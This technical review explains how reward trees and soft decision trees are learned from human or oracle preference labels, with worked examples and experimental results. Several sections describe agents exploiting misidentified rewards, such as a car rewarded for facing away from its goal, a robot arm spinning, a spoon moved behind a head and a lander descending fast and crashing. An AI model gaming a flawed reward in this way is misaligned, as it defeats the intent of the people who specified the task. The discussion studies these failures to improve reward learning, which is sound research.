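With the original six labels, the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum. For a single pair, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred drive leads by 1, 0.007 if it leads by 5, and 0.00005 if it leads by 10. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so the best estimate is infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the same outcome for any contestant that wins every comparison against the others. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses the problem using earlier results on logistic regression, where estimates can also be infinite.

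The exact condition for a finite optimum dates from a 1957 paper by Ford. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it using a graph with an arrow from each preferred trajectory to the one it beat. A finite optimum exists, and is unique up to the arbitrary constant, if and only if one can follow the arrows from any trajectory to any other. The condition fails if some group of trajectories has never lost to the rest, because no arrow then leads into that group from outside.

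Labels from an error-free oracle can never meet this condition, at least when no two returns are equal, because every arrow leads from a higher return to a lower one. Bewley and colleagues used such oracles in their main experiments, so the optimum there was normally infinite. Human evaluators contradict themselves more often, which makes the condition easier to meet, but a single unbeaten trajectory is enough to break it. With 1,000 labels spread over 200 trajectories, each trajectory appears in ten comparisons on average, and the best one might well win all of its comparisons.

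In practice the search ends anyway. Bewley and colleagues use gradient descent and stop when the average loss changes by less than 0.00001 between successive steps. For one pair, if each step widened the gap by 0.1, the search would stop at a gap of about 9.2. With a tolerance ten times looser, it would stop at about 6.9. (Their optimiser, Adam, adjusts its step sizes as it goes, so its actual stopping points will differ.)

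Bewley and colleagues then rescale the estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length. With only two trajectories, this removes any effect of where the search stopped. With more, the stopping point no longer affects the overall scale, but it can still affect the relative spacing of the estimates, and therefore the leaf rewards. Clipping in the original procedure similarly replaces an infinite gap with a finite one whose size depends on a setting. The exact ratio between two leaf rewards therefore means little.

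The rescaling is also convenient because it gives the estimated returns per step a standard deviation of 1 when all runs last equally long.

### One sign for all rewards

A final adjustment shifts the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is 0. The estimates then all have the same sign, as do the leaf rewards, which are averages of them. Bewley and colleagues did this to discourage long flights in the landing task and to make the trees easier to read. If one leaf holds 0.9 and another 0.3, the agent earns 0.6 more for each step it spends in the first instead of the second. With mixed signs, a reader has to weigh "less of a positive reward" against "more of a negative reward", which they describe as awkward mental juggling.

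In the two fixed-length tasks, the sign of the reward does not affect the agent's incentives. They chose positive rewards for these tasks because these seemed easier to interpret, but they stress that this impression is anecdotal and that nobody has tested it properly.

### From returns to leaf rewards

The estimated returns belong to whole trajectories, while the tree needs a reward for each leaf. Let *gᵢ* be the estimated return of trajectory *i*, *Tᵢ* its number of steps, and *n*ᵢₗ the number of those steps that fall in leaf *l*. The leaf's reward is then

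$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

The procedure divides each trajectory's return equally among its steps, then averages these shares over all the steps in the leaf. Drive 4, with a return of 12, contributes 1.2 per step regardless of what the car was doing. Bewley and Lecue justify this uniform credit assignment by pointing out that the labels don't show which steps were responsible for the result, so dividing the return equally requires the fewest assumptions.

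Suppose that the four drives spend 1, 3, 6 and 9 of their ten steps near the goal, and that the tree has a single split between "near" and "far". The example omits the rescaling, which would multiply every return and reward by about 2.24. The returns per step are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the leaf rewards are

$$r_{\text{near}} = \frac{1(0) + 3(0.4) + 6(0.8) + 9(1.2)}{19} \approx 0.88$$

$$r_{\text{far}} = \frac{9(0) + 7(0.4) + 4(0.8) + 1(1.2)}{21} \approx 0.34$$

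The predicted return of drive 1 is 1 × 0.88 + 9 × 0.34, or about 4.0.

| Drive | Estimated return | Steps near | Steps far | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 8.3 |

The rewards are in the right order, but their range has shrunk from 12 to 4.3 because each leaf averages steps from good and bad drives. Drive 1's only near step lowers the reward for "near", and drive 4's only far step raises the reward for "far".

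With two leaves this compression is harmless, since the car should get near the goal and stay there whether the difference is 0.54 or 5.4. With more leaves, the sizes of the differences matter because an agent may have to give up reward in one respect to gain it in another. The averaging is most likely to understate brief but serious events. If a jet loses its comparisons because it dropped below the safe altitude for one step, the procedure spreads the penalty over all 20 steps of the flight. The low-altitude leaf cannot receive a reward below the lowest per-step return of any trajectory, whereas the oracle for the chase subtracts 100 in a single step.

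### Two alternatives that Bewley and Lecue rejected

An alternative is to choose the leaf rewards that best reproduce the estimated returns, again by least squares. For the four drives, this gives about 1.37 for "near" and −0.10 for "far", with predicted returns of 0.5, 3.4, 7.8 and 12.2. These are much closer to the estimated returns of 0, 4, 8 and 12, but the reward for "far" is now negative even though none of the estimated returns are.

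Bewley and Lecue tried this method and found it brittle. It gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step, and rewards near zero to many others. To see how this can happen, suppose the example has a third leaf for "very near", which only drive 4 enters, for one of its nine near steps. Least squares then sets that leaf's reward to the difference between drive 4's estimated return and the total reward from its other steps. If the estimated return rises from 12 to 13, the leaf's reward triples from about 0.5 to 1.5. Under the time-weighted average, the same change moves it from 1.2 to 1.3.

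Least squares is also slow when growing the tree, because every candidate split changes every reward and requires a new regression. A time-weighted average depends only on the steps in its own leaf, so splitting a leaf leaves the other leaves' rewards unchanged.

Their other alternative was TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft built to rate individual video game players from the results of team matches. They treated leaves as players, trajectories as teams and preference labels as match results. TrueSkill can account for players who take part in only some of a match, and this partial participation represents the share of a trajectory spent in a leaf. It also estimates leaf rewards directly from the labels, without first estimating whole-trajectory returns.

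TrueSkill produced robust and highly plausible rewards for a fixed tree. But splitting a leaf changes the number of players on a team, so the whole calculation must be rerun for every candidate threshold. Each run took on the order of seconds. At one second each, testing 10,000 thresholds to add a single split would take almost three hours. TrueSkill might still be useful for recalculating the rewards of a finished tree, where speed matters less, although Bewley and Lecue do not report trying this.

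### Growing the tree

The tree starts as a single leaf that contains every step. The algorithm tries every feature and threshold in every current leaf, adds the best split, and repeats. Bewley and colleagues use the midpoints between neighbouring values in the data as candidate thresholds. Bewley and Lecue originally continued from the existing tree whenever new labels came in, but this tended to preserve poor early splits, so the revised version grows a new tree each time.

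The two versions also disagree about which split is best. The original uses a variance criterion, choosing the split that most reduces the total squared error

$$\sum_l \sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i} - r_l\right)^2$$

The error measures how much the per-step returns vary within each leaf. Before the split, the four drives share one leaf with a reward of 0.6, and the error is 10 × (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 8.0. After the split, the near leaf contributes 2.4 and the far leaf 2.7, for a total of about 5.1.

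CART, the standard method for fitting regression trees, uses the same criterion, so existing software can build the tree very quickly. The software takes each step as a data point, with its trajectory's return per step as the target. The weakness is that the labels affect the choice of split only through the estimated returns.

The revised version uses the 0-1 loss directly, choosing the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted labels. With a single leaf, all four drives have a predicted return of 6, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as errors, so all six predictions are wrong. Splitting on "near" makes all six correct.

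The two criteria can choose different splits. Suppose another feature records whether the goal is east of the starting point, which is true throughout drives 3 and 4 but never in drives 1 and 2. Splitting on this feature gives leaf rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, and predicted returns of 2, 2, 10 and 10 for drives 1 to 4.

| Split | Squared error | Wrong labels out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6 |
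| Near or far | 5.1 | 0 |
| Goal east or not | 1.6 | 2 |

The east split scores much better on the variance criterion, even though the car cannot control where the goal is. The 0-1 criterion selects "near" instead, because the east split leaves drives 1 and 2 tied, and drives 3 and 4 tied. This example is deliberately simple, and with other data the 0-1 criterion could select an equally bad split. But on the aircraft tasks, the 0-1 criterion led to better agents.

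It is also slower, because changing one leaf alters the predicted return of every trajectory that passes through it, and the algorithm has to recheck the labels for those trajectories. Bewley and colleagues tried the negative log-likelihood as a third criterion but found that it took far more computation and was prone to overfitting.

When all trajectories are equally long, counting ties as errors makes almost any first split look like a great improvement. A single leaf gives every trajectory the same total reward, so it gets every label wrong, while a split on even an irrelevant feature breaks ties and gets roughly half the labels right by luck. A better test is how much a split beats the other candidates, but the finished tree does not show that.

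A split that changes the sizes of the gaps but corrects no label also doesn't improve the 0-1 criterion. In the example, the tree therefore stops growing at two leaves, and the returns stay compressed. Under the variance criterion, the tree would keep growing because much of the squared error could still be removed.

Several thresholds may predict the same number of labels correctly. The published pseudocode takes the maximum and has no rule for ties, so if 1.8 metres and 2.3 metres both give six correct predictions, the search order may determine which one appears in the tree. The threshold in a rule can therefore look much more precise than the labels justify.

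### Pruning

Growth stops at 100 leaves, or earlier under the 0-1 criterion if no single split reduces the loss. The algorithm then works backwards and merges pairs of neighbouring leaves until only one leaf is left. At each step it undoes the split whose removal gives the lowest 0-1 loss. This produces a sequence of smaller and smaller trees, from which it chooses the tree *T* that minimises

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(T) + \alpha L_T$$

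where *L*_T is the number of leaves and α is the penalty per leaf. Bewley and colleagues set α to 0.005.

The strictness of this penalty depends on whether the loss is a count or a proportion of wrong labels. Bewley and colleagues define it as a count but plot it as a proportion. If it is a count, 100 leaves add only as much as half a wrong label, so the penalty only selects the smallest tree among those with equally many errors. If it is a proportion, then with 1,000 labels each leaf has to correct five of them to offset its penalty. A proportion seems more likely, since their reported losses are proportions, but anyone reimplementing the method should check this before copying the penalty value.

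If the loss is a proportion, the penalty also becomes stricter as labels accumulate. With 100 labels, correcting one lowers the loss by 0.01, twice the penalty for a leaf, so pruning allows splits that correct only one label. With 1,000 labels, the same correction lowers the loss by only 0.001, so pruning removes those splits. Someone with few labels may therefore want a larger penalty.

Pruning can shrink the tree even when the penalty is zero. In an ordinary regression tree, each split lowers the training error or leaves it unchanged, regardless of the other splits. But a reward tree's predictions depend on the sum of rewards from all the leaves a trajectory visits, so a split that corrected the predictions for three labels when the algorithm added it may become useless or even harmful once later splits change the other rewards.

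In the original procedure, Bewley and Lecue instead pruned the most recently added splits first. They scored each tree by the squared error between the gaps implied by the labels and the gaps predicted by the tree, scaled by the uncertainty of the rewards involved. Their penalty was 0.01 per leaf, again with a limit of 100 leaves. The two versions measure the loss in different units, so the change from 0.01 to 0.005 does not imply a decision to allow bigger trees.

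The two papers also differ on how much the settings matter. Bewley and Lecue found the final tree "sometimes quite sensitive" to the penalty and kept one value for all their tasks to avoid cherry-picking. Bewley and colleagues chose their settings by informal search and took acceptable results on three tasks as a sign that the exact values mattered little. But those results don't show what other settings would have produced, so it is safer to assume that the tree can be sensitive to the penalty. Refitting the tree with half and double the penalty is easy, and a rule that disappears in either refit deserves some suspicion.

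Pruning can only remove splits that growth has found, and greedy growth can miss useful combinations of splits. For example, people might prefer the car to drive fast when it is far from the goal and slowly when it is near. In a leaf that contains steps both far from the goal and near it, splitting on speed or distance alone may correct no labels, even though splitting on both would correct many. Under the 0-1 criterion, the leaf would then not be split. Bewley and colleagues listed a less greedy way of choosing splits among the improvements they wanted, and Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, still listed more scalable and optimal tree learning as future work.

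## Collecting labels as the agent learns, and the errors that biased data causes

The fitting procedure takes its trajectories and labels as given. A poor choice of where the trajectories come from, or of which pairs an evaluator sees, can put bad rules in a tree even when every label is correct.

### Offline and online collection

In offline collection, the trajectories exist before labelling starts. The evaluator compares pairs of them, the algorithm fits a reward tree, and an agent then trains on the finished tree. In online collection, the agent trains on the latest tree while the evaluator is still labelling. The agent adds new trajectories to the dataset, the evaluator labels some of them, and the algorithm refits the tree.

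Offline collection is easier to organise, since many people can label the same recordings at once. But an agent maximising the learned reward may do things that appear in none of the recordings. With online collection, the evaluator sees those things and can mark them down.

However, an online evaluator has to wait for the agent. On one aircraft task, Bewley and colleagues needed about 50,000 runs and nine hours with an agent that learned purely by trial and error. They point out that a human evaluator would have spent most of that time waiting, several minutes for each batch of pairs. An agent that learned to predict the aircraft's motion and planned with those predictions needed 200 runs and at most an hour.

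### Choosing pairs optimistically

With 200 trajectories there are 19,900 possible pairs, and 600 labels cover 3% of them. Bewley and Lecue favour pairs whose returns could turn out to be high. For each trajectory *i* they compute an optimistic estimate

$$u_i = \hat g_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_l n_{il}^2\,v_l}$$

where *ĝᵢ* is the return that the current tree predicts, *n*ᵢₗ is the number of steps in leaf *l*, and *v*ₗ is the variance of the per-step returns behind that leaf's reward. They set λ to 2, so the estimate is two standard deviations above the prediction.

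Suppose drives C and D both have a predicted return of 6, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their optimistic estimates are 8 and 12. The algorithm adds the two estimates in each eligible pair, subtracts the smallest such sum, and draws a pair with probability proportional to the result. If the smallest sum is 16 and a third drive has an estimate of 10, its pair with C has a weight of 2 and its pair with D has a weight of 6, so the pair with D is three times as likely to be drawn.

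Bewley and Lecue expect labels on uncertain trajectories to be the most informative. High reward predictions also need checking, because an agent will move towards any region where the tree overestimates the reward. Labels on good trajectories help the tree distinguish good from excellent behaviour. Without that distinction, an agent may stop improving at a mediocre level.

The uncertainty term is crude because it measures how much the per-step returns in a leaf differ from one another. Unlike the standard error of an average, this spread need not shrink as labels accumulate, so a leaf that both good and bad runs pass through can keep attracting labels long after its average has settled. Bewley and Lecue also report no experiment that isolates the effect of choosing pairs this way, so it is unclear how much the optimism helps.

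### Batches that grow

Online collection can easily give too many labels to early runs. If the evaluator labels three random pairs from the runs so far after every run, a pair of early runs can be drawn many times, but a pair that includes the last run has hardly any chance to be drawn. By Bewley and Lecue's formula for 200 runs, a pair completed by the 11th run would get 19 times as many labels as a pair completed by the 101st. Most of the labels would then describe the agent's least skilled behaviour.

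They correct this by collecting labels after every *f* new runs and only allowing pairs that include at least one of those runs. Each pair is then eligible in exactly one batch. To treat all pairs equally, the evaluator should label the same share of the eligible pairs each time. For *K* labels and *N* runs in total, the size of batch *b* is

$$k_b = \text{round}\left(K\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{N(N-1)}\right)$$

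With 600 labels, 200 runs and a batch after every ten runs, the first batch has 600 × 90 / 39,800 ≈ 1.4 labels, which rounds to 1. The 20th and last batch has 600 × 3,890 / 39,800 ≈ 58.6, which rounds to 59. The last batch is larger because the first ten runs form only 45 pairs, while the last ten add 1,945.

The drawback is that the early trees are built from very few labels. The running totals that Bewley and Lecue plot for RoboCar begin 1, 5, 12 and 22, and the evaluator has given only 145 of the 600 labels by the halfway point. The schedule also requires knowing the number of runs in advance.

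### Random comparisons and a new tree each time

Bewley and colleagues later dropped both the optimistic sampling and the growing batches. Instead, the evaluator compares each new run with a few random earlier ones, or about five if there are 1,000 labels and 200 runs. They found the results satisfactory, though they did not focus on choosing pairs cleverly. This method brings back some of the imbalance. By the end, the tenth run has been in about 20 comparisons on average, 15 of them with later runs, while the last run has been in only about five.

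They also regrow the tree at every update to avoid preserving poor early splits. The batch schedule suggests how this problem arose, since the original algorithm could choose its first splits using only one or five labels. Later updates could add splits below these, but pruning removed the newest splits first, so the root split could be removed only after all the splits below it. Regrowing the tree allows the algorithm to choose the root split again using all the labels.

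The rules still tend to settle, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data than the one before. Five new labels are half the data when the total is 10 and 0.5% when it is 1,000. But regrowing makes it harder to follow one leaf through training, an ability that Bewley and Lecue had presented as a benefit of their incremental version.

### Four tasks, one hour of labels

Bewley and Lecue tested their original algorithm on four simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a craft gently on a pad. In FoodLava, it moves through a small maze to reach "food" in the top right corner while avoiding "lava" on the left. In RoboCar, it drives around four obstacles to a goal. Every experiment used 600 to 620 labels, or about an hour of human time.

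For each task, the offline tests used every run from a reference agent trained on the true reward function, from its first attempts to its last. An oracle or a group of people labelled pairs of these runs, and new agents trained on the reward tree learned from the labels. The table gives the new agents' performance under the true reward.

| Task | Oracle, offline | 62 people, offline | Oracle, online | One person, online |
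|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Matched the reference agent | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly better than offline | Not run |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the reference agent | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly worse than offline | First run failed, second came close to the reference agent |
| FoodLava | Slightly below the reference agent | Failed | Slightly better than offline | First run failed, second came close to the reference agent |
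| RoboCar | Matched the reference agent | Failed | Slightly worse than offline | Not run |

The oracle results are good for so few labels, but the offline ones depend on recordings that someone without a reward function would rarely have. Bewley and Lecue call the reference agents "somewhat contrived". They also fitted only one tree per task offline and trained five agents on it, so the differences between those agents reflect randomness in training and do not show how much the tree would have changed with another set of labels.

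The online oracle runs don't need a reference agent. In one FoodLava run, the algorithm split, merged and re-split a leaf between the eighth and tenth batches. The final region of highest reward began at x = 7.95 and y = 8.06, close to where the food began, at 8 on both axes.

In the offline human experiment, 62 people each rated ten pairs per task in an online survey. They did not know the true reward functions, yet the LunarLander tree gave high reward in a column above the landing pad, and the Pendulum tree gave high reward when the pole was upright and turning slowly. People had ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted which trees would succeed.

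The oracle experiment refitted the tree after every 60 labels and used it to choose the next pairs. The survey ran for a week with people answering at different times, so Bewley and Lecue drew the pairs at random and fitted the tree once at the end. They think periodic updates would have given better results. The random choice of pairs, as well as the people, may therefore have contributed to the failures on FoodLava and RoboCar.

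The aircraft papers used only oracle labels, so they don't add to this evidence from people. In 2023 Bewley and colleagues still listed studies with real experts as future work.

### How labels fail to separate two features

Bewley and Lecue blame causal confusion for both failures. It can arise in the fitting example, where the four ten-step drives spent 1, 3, 6 and 9 steps near the goal and the evaluator always preferred the higher-numbered drive. Suppose the drives also spent 1, 3, 6 and 9 steps in a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position. These need not be the same steps, because the fitting procedure uses only the counts.

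A split on "in the corridor" gives a reward of 0.88 inside and 0.34 outside, and a split on "near the goal" gives the same two values. Both trees predict the same four returns and get all six labels right, so nothing in the labels distinguishes the two rules. Repeating the comparisons, using a better split criterion, or switching to a neural network would not change that.

New drives could distinguish the "near" tree from the corridor tree. Suppose drive 5 stays in the corridor for all ten steps without getting near the goal, while drive 6 heads for a goal off to one side and spends eight steps near it but only one in the corridor. The "near" tree predicts returns of 3.4 for drive 5 and 7.8 for drive 6, while the corridor tree predicts 8.8 and 4.0. The trees rank the two drives in opposite orders, so one label on this pair would contradict one of the trees. If the recordings contain no such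 drives, the order of the search may decide which feature the tree uses, and an agent that trains on the corridor tree will learn to imitate drive 5.

The failure in FoodLava has a slightly different cause. The fitted tree gave high reward to the whole upper third of the maze, so the agent went there but had no incentive to continue to the food. One more split could have separated the food from the rest, but the procedure divides each trajectory's return equally among its steps, and most of the recorded runs that reached the upper third also reached the food. Suppose nine out of ten such runs earn a return of 1 per step, the tenth stops short of the food and earns 0, and all ten spend the same number of steps on the approach. The approach then gets a reward of 0.9, almost as much as the food.

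### Why the RoboCar tree rewarded facing away

The tree that Bewley and Lecue fitted to the RoboCar survey has eight leaves. The car starts at a vertical position of 0 on the map, facing right. A bearing of 0 means the goal is straight ahead, and bearings beyond about ±2.2 radians mean it is behind the car.

| Distance to goal | Vertical position | Bearing to goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
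| Below 1.16 | Any | Any | 0.613 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | Any | Any | 0.047 |
| 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | Any | −0.565 |
| 5.84 or more | Below −1.64 | Any | −0.458 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 2.18 or more | 0.254 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −0.676 to 2.18 | −0.050 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −2.15 to −0.676 | −0.410 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | Below −2.15 | 0.149 |

The first two rows are sensible. The next two penalise leaving a corridor around the starting line. Bewley and Lecue trace this to the starting position, which made goals to the right easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead.

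Inside the corridor, the tree rewards the car for facing away from the goal. Many successful runs began by turning away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for a long time. Far from the goal, a step facing it was therefore more likely to come from an unsuccessful run. The two thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18, are almost symmetric, which suggests a regular pattern in the data. Bewley and Lecue found no explanation for the split at −0.676 and attributed it to chance.

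By the 50th run of training, one agent had learned to avoid the two leaves outside the corridor, which limited what it explored afterwards. Its visits to the goal peaked around run 700 and then fell. In run 950 it spent 104 of its 200 steps within 1.16 of the goal and earned a learned return of about 63. In run 975 it spent all 200 steps far from the goal with the goal behind it, and still earned about 51. (The paper's text assigns run 975 to the leaf worth −0.050, but that would give a return of −10, and the paper describes the run as among the top 10%. The figure, which has the leaf worth 0.254, must be right.) Such a small difference in return would explain why the agent never fully committed to reaching the goal.

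Bewley and Lecue inferred this diagnosis from the tree, and they do not report testing their prediction that a different starting position or a better balanced set of recordings would remove the corridor rule. Biased recordings cannot be the whole explanation, because the offline oracle experiment used the same recordings and its agents matched the reference agent. The survey labels or the random choice of pairs must also have contributed. The tree has no split that penalises contact with obstacles, even though contact was among the features, which hints at a problem with the labels. Bewley and Lecue suggest that people may not have marked collisions down consistently.

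### The same error with 52,326 labels

Causal confusion is more likely with few labels, but it can occur even with many. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using neural networks as reward functions and oracles as evaluators. Their tasks included Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

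For each task, they trained an expert agent on the true reward, mixed in random actions at rates from 0 to 100%, and recorded 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. The oracle labelled all 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They then trained a network on these labels and used its output as the reward to train an agent.

| Task | New labels predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
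|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

To check whether the agents had trained badly, Tien and colleagues scored them with the learned rewards. In all three tasks, the unsuccessful agent got a higher return under the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did, so the learned reward caused the failures.

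In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joints correlated slightly with higher reward in the recordings, and spinning moved the joints at speeds that the recordings hardly covered. Performance improved almost proportionally as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the network had misused a relevant one. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached from in front of the face, so the network rewarded a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. The robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

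A tree limits this kind of error because its reward is constant beyond the outermost threshold. Spinning faster would eventually stop earning more reward, whereas a network's reward can keep rising. But the outermost leaf could still have the highest reward in the tree, in which case the agent would still spin. Tien and colleagues did not test trees.

When the oracle made random mistakes on close comparisons, the agents' performance fell sharply, even though fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and accuracy on new labels stayed high. One model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out labels produced a worse agent than another with 98.5%. A low 0-1 loss is therefore not reliable evidence that a reward tree has found the right features.

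Missing features did even more damage. In a version of Feeding where the network received every relevant feature and learned a good reward, 97% of attempts succeeded. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, only 4% succeeded, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The task was still feasible, since an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information. In Itch Scratching, the network had all the measurements it needed to recognise a scratch, but it learned to do so only when Tien and colleagues supplied "scratched" as a feature. A person who chooses the features for a tree can include such a feature from the start, if they think of it.

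Bewley and colleagues take their claim that larger models are more prone to causal confusion from this work, but its results are more mixed. Larger networks did worse with the smallest set of labels, but in Feeding they did steadily better with the largest set.

Tien and colleagues also cast doubt on whether collecting labels online fixes the problem. Starting from the offline labels, they repeatedly took ten runs from the latest agent, had the oracle compare them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training both the network and the agent. After 50 rounds, the network still predicted labels well and the agent still performed badly. Bewley and Lecue were more hopeful, and their online RoboCar tree rewarded both being near the goal and facing towards it. But that tree used oracle labels, which had also worked offline, and they did not try RoboCar online with a human evaluator.

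Newer work tries to get more information from each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has evaluators add a short written reason, and trains the reward model so that the feature mentioned in the reason accounts for the preference. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which studies language models, trains on tied pairs to reduce reliance on irrelevant attributes. In the example of the four drives, if two spend equally long near the goal but one spends far longer in the corridor, a tie between them implies that time in the corridor is worth nothing. The revised reward-tree algorithm records only wins and losses, so it would have to be changed to use ties.

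### A reward fixed too early

The online experiments with a human evaluator failed in another way. Bewley and Lecue ran these experiments only on FoodLava and LunarLander because of the labour involved, and one of the two authors was the only participant. In the first experiment on each task, the participant gave all 600 labels during the first 100 training runs. The reward then stayed fixed while the agent trained for another 300 runs in FoodLava and 100 in LunarLander.

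Both agents soon earned high returns under the learned reward, but after the 100th run their true performance gradually declined. The region of highest reward was too wide. In FoodLava it extended beyond the food, so the agent sometimes stopped just outside. In LunarLander the tree rewarded being close to the ground regardless of speed, and the agent learned to come down fast and crash.

A rule like this can look fine while the agent is still unskilled. If every run that gets close to the ground is better than every run that drifts away, the labels give no reason to add a split on speed. The split is needed only once the agent is good at reaching the ground, and by then the participant had stopped labelling. The batch schedule adds to the problem because the participant never judges the behaviour that results from the last batch. With 600 labels over 100 runs, that batch contains about 115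 labels, nearly a fifth of the total.

In a second attempt, Bewley and Lecue spread the same 600 labels over 300 of the 400 training runs in FoodLava and 190 of the 200 in LunarLander. The FoodLava tree now gave its highest reward only at the food. The LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55, which taught the agent to brake. Both agents nearly matched the reference agent's performance and did not decline later.

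Spreading the labels out is sensible and needs no extra labels, but the evidence for it is limited. Each setting was tested only once, and after the first test the participant had practice and knew what had gone wrong. In LunarLander, the agent also trained for only ten runs after the reward became fixed, which left little time for a decline to appear. The 100 runs in FoodLava are a better test. Someone using this method could reserve a few labels, train the agent for longer on the fixed reward, and check whether the evaluator still prefers the newest runs.

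### When people do not add up steps

The fitting procedure assumes that evaluators add up scores for the steps, so the order of the steps should not matter. Suppose drive P spends its first five steps near the goal and its last five far away, and drive Q does the reverse. A tree that splits only on nearness gives them equal returns. But someone who gives extra weight to endings will prefer Q, and this label counts as an error for the tree.

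The fitting algorithm can correct the error only by splitting on some other feature that separates Q from P, such as the corridor if Q happened to take place there. A consistent human habit can therefore have the same effect as a biased set of recordings. Tien and colleagues tested a mild version of this habit, using an oracle that gave a step 100 steps before the end about 37% of the weight of the last one. They report that this too made the learned rewards worse.

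Bewley and Lecue's side-by-side videos limit the extra weight evaluators give to endings, and should also reduce the tendency to judge the second run by the standard of the first. They don't stop evaluators from being influenced by imagined outcomes, such as a crash that a landing narrowly avoided. If evaluators favour cars that were about to arrive, the tree will reward being about to arrive, and an agent can collect that reward indefinitely by never arriving. The FoodLava agent that stopped short of the food behaved this way. Bewley and Lecue attribute its behaviour to the equal division of returns among steps, but evaluators giving credit for an expected success would have produced a similar tree.

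In a review cited by Bewley and Lecue, Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge an agent by both what it has done and what they expect it to do next. They also note that methods that ignore this expectation have had good results, as the Pendulum and LunarLander trees did. Bewley and Lecue still think that ignoring it could seriously misdescribe human judgement, and they name a more realistic way of dividing a run's value among its steps as an important direction for future work.

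## Training a soft decision tree by gradient descent

Bewley and Lecue fit their trees in stages because gradient descent cannot adjust a hard threshold. A soft decision tree, also called a differentiable decision tree, uses a smooth threshold instead. It sends every input down both branches of each node with learned probabilities, so gradient descent can train all of its parts together, as in a neural network. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) used such trees as policies. *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Kalra and Brown, 2022), a workshop paper with two test domains, used them as reward functions. In the full version, which appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, Kalra and Brown present the trees as a kind of "alignment debugger" for finding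 faults in a reward before any agent trains on it.

### Routing by probability

A node in a soft tree computes the probability of going left,

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(k(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)\big)$$

where **x** is the list of inputs, **w** holds one weight per input, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The number *k* sets how sharp the decision is.

Suppose a node for the car uses only distance to the goal and sends an input left with probability σ(*k*(2 − distance)). With *k* = 1, the probability is 0.73 at 1 metre, 0.50 at 2 metres, 0.27 at 3 metres and 0.05 at 5 metres. With *k* = 10, it is above 0.9999 at 1 metre and below 0.0001 at 3 metres, so the node behaves almost exactly like the hard test "distance below 2".

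If the left leaf has a reward of 1 and the right leaf 0, with *k* = 1, a step at 3 metres gets a reward of 0.27. Moving the threshold from 2 to 2.1 metres raises that to 0.29, although the step is still beyond the threshold. In a hard tree, the reward would be 0 both times. The small change in reward changes the return, the predicted preference and the loss, and gradient descent uses the change in loss to determine which way to move the threshold.

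The formula allows a node to use more than one input. After training, most nodes have non-zero weights on every input, so a single test might use a weighted sum of distance, heading error and speed. This kind of split is called oblique because its boundary can be a slanted line.

For images, every pixel is an input. Kalra and Brown used the formula above for small pictures of digits and a more powerful node for Atari screens. The Atari node slides a small learned filter across the screen (a convolution), applies a simple non-linear function, and then computes the weighted sum. In both designs, each node takes the original input, not the output of the node above it, so one can examine a node without first decoding its parents.

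### Two kinds of leaf

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the routing probabilities along the path to it. The tree's reward is the average of the leaf values *v*, weighted by these probabilities:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(\mathbf{x})\,v_\ell$$

Kalra and Brown tried two ways of setting the leaf values. A list leaf (their term is "multi-class reward leaf") chooses from rewards the user lists in advance, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. It learns a probability for each reward, and its value during training is the average of the rewards weighted by those probabilities. A range leaf ("min-max reward interpolation leaf") needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns a value between them.

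A single run of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss trains the routing weights and leaf values together. This avoids estimating each trajectory's return in a separate stage and then dividing it equally among the steps.

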